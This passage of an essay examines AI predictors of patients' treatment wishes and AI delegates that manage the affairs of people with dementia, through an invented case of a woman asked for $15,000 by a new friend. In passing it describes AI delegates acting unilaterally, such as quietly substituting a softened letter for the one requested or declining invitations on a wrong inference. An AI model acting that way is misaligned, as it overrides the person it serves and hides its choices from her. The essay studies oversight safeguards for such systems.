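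There is also disagreement about what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues now say it should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, which may differ from what she would actually have said. If she had always refused injections because she was terrified of needles, they don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug from her now. This is sensible here, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers check predictions against what people say they want, so a model that correctly ignored her fear would count as wrong. It also makes a model's mistakes easier to excuse. When Toubia and colleagues' digital twins accepted a risky vaccine that nearly half of the real people refused, someone could have said that the twins were right to discount an irrational fear. Unless the patient has said which of her fears she would like others to ignore, a surrogate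 would be safer treating her refusals as her real wishes.

### Whether surrogates would give in to it

Families might find it hard to disagree with a numerical prediction. A husband who believes his wife would have wanted to live may feel that he has to prove it once the predictor gives a 72% chance that she wouldn't. Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates already have to justify their views to doctors. They would offer families counselling about what the predictor can and can't do. They also think disagreement with the predictor could be useful, because it might lead a surrogate to notice that he was thinking about his own grief or the cost of care.

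This is possible, but they acknowledge that it needs testing. Research on complacency with automation gives some reason for concern. Surrogates are also exhausted and frightened, and many would be glad for someone else to decide. The predictor is partly meant to relieve some of that burden, and it is hard to do this without also encouraging surrogates to defer to it.

How much a surrogate should defer to a predictor depends on what the prediction adds to the surrogate's own judgment. Suppose a daughter is right about two-thirds of yes-or-no treatment choices, the predictor is right about 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in about 57% of cases and be right in about 82% of those. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only about 54% of the time, so the daughter has reason to look for more evidence rather than defer to it. Agreement should reassure her, but less so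 if she and the predictor tend to be wrong about the same unusual patients.

A strong default would make matters worse, because the hospital would follow the predictor in disagreements where its predictions were barely more accurate than chance. Current evidence justifies only the weakest of Rid and Wendler's three roles, in which the prediction informs a discussion and has no special status.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful

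Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor fails even as an aid. If the patient's records contain evidence that bears on the decision, the family should read that evidence directly. If they don't, the model's prediction is only a guess based on data about other people. Her example is a patient whose data show that she orders Chinese takeaway and watches horror films. If people like that happened to refuse life support more often, the model might predict her refusal correctly, but only by using the same kind of impersonal statistics that the personalised predictor was meant to replace.

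Reading the evidence directly also preserves context, most of which training discards. A remark like "just shoot me if I end up like that" means something different in a letter to a sister after a funeral than in a joke about a boring meeting. The family also can't tell from the model's answer whether it came from the patient's letters or from everybody else's, and an answer in her own style would seem more personal than it was. Marchegiani also objects to Earp and colleagues' plan to train the model more heavily on important records. If people already know which records are important, she says, they can read them.

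She instead proposes a tool that would search the patient's records for statements relevant to the decision. It would show each statement word for word with its date, source and context, and separate those for the treatment from those against it. The family and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

Earp and colleagues published their reply to critics a month before her article appeared, so it doesn't answer her directly. The best answer is probably that patients often leave some evidence of what they would want, but not enough to be decisive. A patient may have written nothing about feeding tubes but left 300 messages that give some indication of how she feels about pain, dependence, her church and taking risks. No single message settles the matter, and a family reading all 300 might not weigh them well, but a model could do better. Park and colleagues' results offer some support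 for this. Agreement was nine points higher with interviews than with demographic facts, although the interviews contained the answer to only about one question in ten. If the demographic model was wrong on about 40% of those questions, as it was overall, correcting all those errors would account for only four of the nine points. The rest probably came from indirect evidence.

But those were survey questions, and nobody has shown that models can do the same for treatment choices. Park and colleagues also got their largest further gain by training on other people's answers, which Marchegiani thinks a personalised predictor should not rely on. So the most accurate predictor may have the weakest claim to represent the patient.

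Her argument holds where the evidence is clear or missing, and it is strong enough to justify changing the design. A predictor should show the statements it found before giving a probability, and indicate when it found none. A search tool would need testing too, because it can miss an important letter, and deciding whether a statement favors or opposes treatment takes judgment.

### From one treatment to thirty decisions a day

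A delegate that runs someone's household could have much better evidence of that person's preferences than a predictor of treatment choices has. Few people have ever decided whether to accept a feeding tube, but most have decided many times whether to accept an invitation, renew a subscription or lend money to a relative. A predictor's 70% accuracy on resuscitation is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a delegate would handle someone's invitations.

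Marchegiani's dilemma also has less force for small, frequent decisions. When the evidence is clear, a family can read it once before deciding about a feeding tube, but they can't search old emails 30 times a day to decide matters like whether to renew a magazine. A delegate saves them that work, even if a careful reader could have made the same prediction. For a decision the person has never faced, such as a move to a care home, the delegate may have no relevant evidence, and Marchegiani's objection applies in full.

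However, Earp and colleagues' replies to their critics often assume that a person makes each decision. The family can ignore the prediction, look for the email, ask the doctor and take responsibility. A delegate that acts alone sends the reply before anyone can do these things. If it was as accurate as the best Swiss model and made 30 decisions a day, it would get about nine of them wrong. That accuracy might be good enough to help a family start discussing a patient's treatment, but not to replace the discussion.

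Mistakes in daily decisions can also reinforce one another. Wilkinson and colleagues worry that predicting a young patient's future preferences could help create them. Something similar could happen to an old woman whose delegate wrongly concludes from a quiet winter that she prefers to be alone. It declines a lunch, then a birthday party, and after a few months her friends stop inviting her. The delegate becomes more confident that it was right because her record now contains no social contact. Each declined invitation does little harm by itself, so a surrogate who reviewed only large decisions would never see the problem.

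Drafting an advance directive from predictions could prevent some of this. While she still had capacity, her delegate could turn its predictions into perhaps 40 simple rules, such as accepting any invitation from her sister or giving each grandchild $100 at birthdays. She would go through them with someone who knows her well and change whatever was wrong. The rules she kept would be her own decisions, and her surrogate could check whether the delegate was following them without guessing what she would have wanted. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI can nudge people towards particular wording when it helps them write down their wishes, so it would be better to ask her each question before showing her the predicted answer.

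She couldn't cover everything this way. If her grandson later asked for $5,000 to start a business, a rule about birthdays wouldn't settle it. The delegate could find what she had said about him and about money, and what she did when her own son asked for a loan, and give it to her surrogate. It should not answer the grandson itself.

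## Whose wishes count, and who supervises, as a mind declines

Passing the grandson's request to a surrogate is straightforward once everyone agrees that his grandmother can no longer decide it. For years before that, she may make some decisions well and others badly while remaining the only person who corrects her delegate. Many families will go through this. In *The problem of value change*, Sergeant (2024) estimates that 57.4 million people had dementia in 2019 and expects the number to pass 150 million by 2050.

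### No single day for the handover

*It changes your mind*, a paper on deciding for people with dementia, points out that decision-making capacity differs from one decision to another and can fluctuate over time. Pope (2023) notes in lecture slides on advance directives that a patient may have capacity in the morning and lack it later the same day. He adds that a person who can't make a complex decision may still be able to appoint an agent. So a woman who can no longer judge an investment may still be able to say whom she trusts to judge it for her.

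Suppose a woman whose mind is declining can understand a decision about a large gift on 70% of mornings, and that one morning doesn't affect the next. If a doctor visits once and finds her capable, there is still a 30% chance that she won't be the next day. It is better to ask her on three mornings, because the chance that she is capable on at least one of them is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If she gives the same answer each time, she has very probably given it at least once while capable, even if nobody can tell on which morning. Her bad days may come in runs, so the three mornings should be spread over a few weeks.

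Families and doctors often look for a single verdict on a person's capacity. Largent, Peterson and Karlawish (2023) say in *Supported decision making* that many people with mild dementia have *marginal capacity*, somewhere between adequate and inadequate, and that others too often overlook this category. Software makes the mistake easy to repeat, because a single switch that moves a whole account from mother to daughter is simpler to build than separate settings for gifts, bills and visitors.

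### A payment to a new friend

In an invented example, Ruth is 78 and has early dementia. Her delegate has answered her email for eight years and now also pays her bills. She has never given anyone more than $1,000, but one morning she tells the delegate to send $15,000 to Martin, whom she met two months ago.

She may have changed her mind about money. People make close friends late in life, and at 78 she may see less point in saving. If so, she can probably say what the money is for and roughly what she will have left, and she will still want the same thing next week.

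Martin may also be putting pressure on her. If so, her email might contain signs of it, such as a deadline, an unusual payment method, a run of smaller gifts, or instructions that always follow his phone calls.

Or the request may be a symptom of dementia. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* lists disinhibition and delusions among its effects. Ruth might buy other things she has never wanted, name a different sum each time she asks, or believe that Martin is her late brother.

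The delegate can see more of this evidence than any relative can, but each sign helps with only part of the question. Suppose that people who know Ruth would at first put the chances at 60% for a change of mind, 25% for pressure and 15% for a symptom. The delegate then reports that she asked it not to tell her daughter. Say she would do this 10% of the time after a real change of mind, 60% of the time under pressure and 20% of the time because of a symptom. Next, she repeats the request on three separate mornings, which she would do 90%, 80% and 20% of the time respectively. Treating the two signs as independent, Bayes' rule gives:

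| | Change of mind | Pressure | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this evidence | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| After she asks for secrecy | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| After she also repeats the request | 30% | 66.7% | 3.3% |

The inputs are made up, but they show why people can be too reassured by a repeated request. Repetition nearly rules out a passing symptom, but it hardly changes how likely a change of mind is compared with pressure, because someone Martin phones every evening would also keep making the same request. To tell those two apart, somebody would have to ask Ruth when he hasn't been in touch, or find out who he is. The explanations can also overlap, since dementia may make her easier to pressure, and she may be truly fond of a man who is cheating her.

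Ruth's delegate would respond differently under each of the four views on autonomy. Its task of paying bills doesn't cover gifts, but Ruth has now explicitly asked for this one. If she has changed her mind, it should send the money. If the request is part of a fraud, it may refuse to take part. If the request is a symptom of her decline, it has no clear ground for refusing until other people have given a surrogate authority over large gifts.

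A delegate trained to decide as Ruth would have decided will find nothing like this gift in eight years of her email. It would probably predict that she would refuse. Refusing would protect her from Martin and from her illness, but it would also block the gift if she had really changed her mind. If the delegate is unsure, it is supposed to ask Ruth, but her judgment is in doubt.

If the provider owes Ruth fiduciary duties, it could hardly ignore a deadline and a request for secrecy recorded in its own logs. The duty of care would require it to stop and check. But a human agent must follow lawful instructions, and confidentiality limits what the delegate may tell Ruth's daughter. In practice, it would therefore warn Ruth, wait, and contact only people she had already agreed to involve.

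Under the view that people should make consequential decisions, the delegate would gather the emails and the bank balance, send nothing, and leave the decision to a person, though it isn't obvious whether that person should be Ruth. Under all four views, the delegate has some reason to pause when it suspects fraud. What should happen after the pause depends partly on whether Ruth's earlier wishes or her present ones have more authority.

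### Earlier wishes against present ones

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for the earlier wishes. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asked whether people with dementia should be free to give away their money as they wish. He thought the answer depended on why we respect choices that seem unwise. One possible reason is that people usually know their own interests best, which would give Ruth little protection once she could no longer follow an argument. But Dworkin didn't think this was the real reason, because competent people are also allowed to do things they themselves believe are bad for them, like smoking.

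He proposed instead the integrity view, which holds that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. On this view, a mildly demented person whose choices are reasonably stable and fit her earlier life reasonably well is still in charge of her life and is entitled to make even a foolish gift. Someone whose choices systematically contradict one another has lost the right to decide against her own interests. Others must still do what is best for her, which can mean letting her have her way if opposing her would upset her more than the decision would harm her.

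Dworkin judged this ability as a whole, not decision by decision. He also denied that a patient who is occasionally lucid, but wants something different each time, has autonomy "periodically", because shaping a life takes time. On his account, one clear morning wouldn't entitle Ruth to make the gift, though she would come closer to being entitled if she wanted the same thing on several mornings, for reasons that made sense in her life.

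Dworkin argued that when someone loses the ability to direct her life, the decisions she made while she had it should keep their authority. He called this *precedent autonomy*. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and later begs for one. Dworkin thought doctors should give him the blood if he is competent when he begs, because he has changed his mind. But if the accident that made him need blood has also deranged him, a transfusion would violate his autonomy, even though he is asking for it. Similarly, while she was well, Ruth might have told her delegate never to give more than $1,000 to anyone she had known for less than a year. She could cancel this rule as long as she was capable of deciding to, so the rule wouldn't remove the need to judge her capacity.

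Like Funer and Hempeler, Dworkin gave a prediction less authority than a decision. He required the person to have actually made a decision that anticipated their present circumstances. If a delegate inferred from eight years of email that Ruth would have refused Martin, Dworkin would have treated that inference only as evidence about what is good for her.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin divided a person's interests into two kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. *Experiential interests* concern how life feels, such as the enjoyment of a meal. *Critical interests* are interests in what a person values coming about, even if she never experiences it. For example, a sailor's interest in having his wooden boat preserved can outlast him. Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with advanced dementia. A medical student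 who knew her called her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that she had earlier refused any treatment to prolong a life with dementia. He held that her critical interests were still hers, and that respecting her autonomy meant following the refusal.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), her reply to the book, argues that while a patient can still enjoy and take part in her life, others should sometimes disregard her directive to hasten death. Dresser's earlier work stressed that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. She has also questioned how well people can choose for a later self, and *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) cites research showing that people often overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being. Patients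 adapt, and many forget the values that led them to write the directive.

Dresser also argued that severe dementia might leave a different person, whom the earlier one would have no right to bind. Dworkin believed that the same person survives, and admitted that many of his conclusions would fail if he was wrong. *Research Advance Directives* replies that a directive's authority needn't depend on its author and the patient being strictly the same person. The dispute matters little for Ruth so far, since hardly anyone would say that early dementia has made her a different person.

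Dworkin and Dresser also disagree less about money than about medical treatment. Dresser defends the patient's present interests, which are not the same as whatever she asks for today, and losing $15,000 to a fraud serves neither those interests nor her earlier ones. If Martin is a real friend, Dworkin would let a mildly demented Ruth make the gift. He and Dresser would disagree later, if Ruth could no longer direct her life and wanted to spend money she had always meant for her grandchildren's education.

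Unlike a decision about life-saving treatment, money can be divided. Suppose Ruth has $90,000 in savings and now mainly wants to take Martin to lunch every week. At $60 a week, ten years of lunches would cost about $31,000 and leave the grandchildren almost two-thirds of the savings. A surrogate could therefore satisfy most of both wishes without deciding whether the earlier or the current one has authority. The surrogate would have to choose only if care costs had already used up most of the savings.

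### Helping her decide

Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia article, thinks Dworkin combined the ability to value something with the ability to work out how to act on that value, and that dementia can separate the two. Sergeant retells Jaworska's example of a patient who couldn't name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom, but wanted to volunteer for research because she believed in helping her "fellow man". Jaworska holds that such a patient's present values still have authority and that a surrogate should help the patient act on them.

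This suits a delegate well, because it is good at working out how to get something done. If Ruth says she wants to thank Martin for driving her to the hospital, the delegate can explain what $15,000 would mean for her rent and suggest a $200 present. It must make the suggestion openly. In Yang's experiment, most people who received a softened letter in place of the one they had asked for sent it anyway, and someone with memory problems may be even less likely to notice the substitution.

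*Supported decision-making* gives this kind of help a formal structure. The person chooses someone to help her but makes the decision herself, whereas a surrogate would decide for her. The idea draws on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. According to *A Real Bucket of Worms*, a study of how people with dementia and their families view supported decision-making, the convention gives everyone equal legal capacity and obliges states to support people in exercising it. *Supported Decision Making With People at the Margins of Autonomy* (2021) recommends this approach for people whose abilities fluctuate. Its process starts by identifying the areas in which the person needs help, and she and her supporter then agree on what that help will be. The Penn Memory Center says that a written agreement can cover money as well as health, and that the person can show it to a lawyer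 or financial manager.

A good supporter helps a person think through a decision as well as supplying facts. *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* considers someone who asks a friend for help deciding whether to take out a loan. Most people would think the friend had done an inadequate job if they only provided the relevant information. Ruth's supporter should similarly ask why Martin needs the money and what she would do if he never repaid it. But a supporter can influence the answer by how they word the question. "Would you like to help Martin?" and "Would you like to give away a sixth of your savings?" describe the same payment. Since a delegate may ask such questions every week, somebody should occasionally check how it words them.

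*Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found little evidence that any specific method helps people with dementia take a greater part in decisions about their care. Studies often combined the patient's and the carer's involvement in one measure, which makes it hard to tell how much the patient decided. Support may still be worthwhile because it prepares the helper to decide later. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* argues that someone who has first helped a person make decisions will be a better surrogate, having followed how her wishes developed. If Ruth's daughter starts by going through the delegate's questions with her, she won't have to reconstruct her mother's views from a log five years later.

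### What the delegate should go on learning

If Ruth's delegate keeps training on her answers, and her illness leads her to praise it for paying Martin, it may treat the next stranger's request for money as routine. A developer can prevent this by freezing the model, but then the delegate will keep declining lunch with Martin because it was trained only on answers Ruth gave before she met him.

Suppose that each year Ruth really changes her mind about 5% of her remaining settled decisions, and her illness distorts another 10%. After four years, a delegate that kept to her original decisions would be out of date on about 19% of them (1 − 0.95⁴), while one that copied every new answer would have absorbed a distortion in about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), so keeping the original decisions would lead to fewer errors. If the illness distorted only 2% a year, the delegate that copied new answers would be wrong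 on about 8% and would be the better choice. But a developer can't observe the two rates separately, because both kinds of change look the same in Ruth's answers.

Philosophers disagree about a similar question. Sergeant describes Karin Jongsma's view that choosing new values differs from losing old ones. An athlete who can no longer run may decide to care about other things, but people with dementia don't choose what they forget, so Jongsma doesn't think their remaining values should override those they held before. Her view would favour a frozen delegate. She and her colleagues also distinguish preferences, which rest on values developed over time, from momentary wishes.

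Sergeant replies that people choose few of their values, since most come from parents, schooling and chance. He argues that others respect those values because the person affirms them. He imagines Carl, who watched his grandmother stop recognising him and refuses in advance any life-extending care if he reaches that stage. A car crash then erases his memory of her illness, and when his doctor reminds him of the refusal, he no longer agrees with it. Carl didn't choose to forget, but Sergeant thinks the doctor should obviously respect his new wish.

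The example shows that a change of values can count even if an injury caused it. It is weaker evidence about someone with advanced dementia, because after the crash Carl can still understand what he is changing. Sergeant answers that the ability to value can outlast formal capacity, which also depends on things like verbal fluency and working memory. This is plausible, and it suggests a test that a delegate's designers could use. A wish should influence the model if Ruth affirms it repeatedly, on different days and when the person who benefits is absent, but not if it is a sudden impulse that she never mentions again.

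The designers could also freeze some parts of the delegate and let others learn. The delegate needs new facts, such as a carer's name or the date of a hospital appointment, however ill she is. It can keep learning which visitors and meals she enjoys, because she remains the best authority on those. Its estimate of her willingness to send money to strangers should stay fixed until a person approves a change. The freeze date is hard to choose because the illness may have affected her decisions before anyone diagnosed it. If the provider has kept a dated record of her answers, as Gwern suggests, it can retrain the model from an earlier point.

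A frozen copy could also serve as an alarm. The provider would run it alongside the learning version and count how often the two differ on real messages. If they differ on 3% of messages in January and 12% in June, something has changed, though it may only be that Ruth has moved house. A person should then visit her, rather than the delegate deciding that she has lost capacity.

### Safeguards and what they cost

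Most protections in current products rely on the user. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for acknowledging that agents create new risks and then treating the user as responsible for preventing harm. A confirmation button does little for Ruth, because she is losing the judgment she needs to use it well.

Her own earlier instructions can do more. Funer and Hempeler describe digital tools that help people plan their medical care by simulating future situations, pointing out contradictions in their answers and letting them revise their wishes over time. Some tools are designed for people with dementia, and language models can simplify the wording. Reviews report that users like web-based planning programs and that the programs lead more people to document their wishes, although one review of American apps found the apps limited in quality and scope. A delegate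 could use the same method for money. While Ruth was well, it could have asked her, "If a friend of two months wanted $15,000, what should I do?"

Her answer would be most useful if it concerned procedure. A rule like "never give money to new friends" depends on a forecast of what she will value at 78, the kind of forecast Dresser distrusts. "Wait two weeks and call my sister" protects her without assuming that she will never make a friend worth helping. But if Ruth is still capable, she might find the call humiliating. She should be able to change the rule, but only after the same two-week wait, so that Martin can't talk her out of it in an afternoon.

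Delays make sense for large gifts but are irritating for small ones. Suppose that 10% of Ruth's unusual gifts are mistakes or frauds, and that a person who reviews them during a delay stops half of these. For a gift of *L* dollars, the delay saves 0.10 × 0.5 × *L* on average. That is $750 for the payment to Martin and $2 for a $40 birthday present. If the trouble and embarrassment of a delay are as bad for Ruth as losing $50, a delay is worthwhile for gifts above $1,000. Nine out of ten delays will still hold up a gift she meant to make, so the delegate should tell her plainly that the gift is on hold, for how long, and who will review it.

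Below that limit, Ruth should have some money that nobody questions. The encyclopedia describes Seana Shiffrin's view that people's control over their experience through their own choices deserves protection as long as they can choose at all. With $200 a month of her own, Ruth could give Martin presents without explaining herself, and she could lose at most $2,400 a year to him this way.

Someone has to do the reviews, ideally a person Ruth names while she still can. Five cases a week at ten minutes each would take about 43 hours a year, which is manageable for a relative but a lot to ask of a neighbour. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the rest, including the invitations the delegate has declined. This takes away some of Ruth's privacy, so she could list in advance the correspondence the reviewer may never open.

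A doctor or another qualified person should reassess her capacity for each kind of decision at fixed intervals, and sooner if the delegate's alarm goes off. With a review every six months, a sharp decline could go unnoticed for almost that long, while monthly reviews would be expensive and tiring for her. Reassessment should also allow her to regain decisions she has lost. According to Pope's slides, some incapacity is reversible and doctors should restore capacity where they can, so she shouldn't permanently lose control of her finances to someone else because of a bad fortnight during an illness.

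Ruth's daughter, the reviewer, may be a bigger danger than Martin. She can block gifts, and if she expects to inherit, she may eventually benefit from each one she blocks. She could sincerely come to see each of Ruth's new friendships as a symptom. If she also holds Ruth's durable power of attorney and set up the delegate herself, Ruth may have nobody else to complain to.

A second person, with no interest in the estate, should therefore receive a monthly list of every payment and refusal. The delegate should pay the daughter only small reimbursements with receipts unless this person agrees to more, and it should refuse any attempt by the daughter to widen her own powers. If Ruth complains about her daughter's decisions, the delegate should send the complaint directly to the second person, even if it sounds confused. An honest daughter will find some of this insulting, and the daughter and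 the second person can still defeat these safeguards if they collude.

Some people have neither a daughter nor a trustworthy friend. They could pay a professional, but at $100 an hour, even two hours a month would cost $2,400 a year, as much as Ruth's allowance for presents. For someone who can't afford that, the safest course is to agree, while she is still well enough, that the delegate will handle only regular bills and small purchases and will refer anything larger to whichever public guardian or social service is responsible for her.
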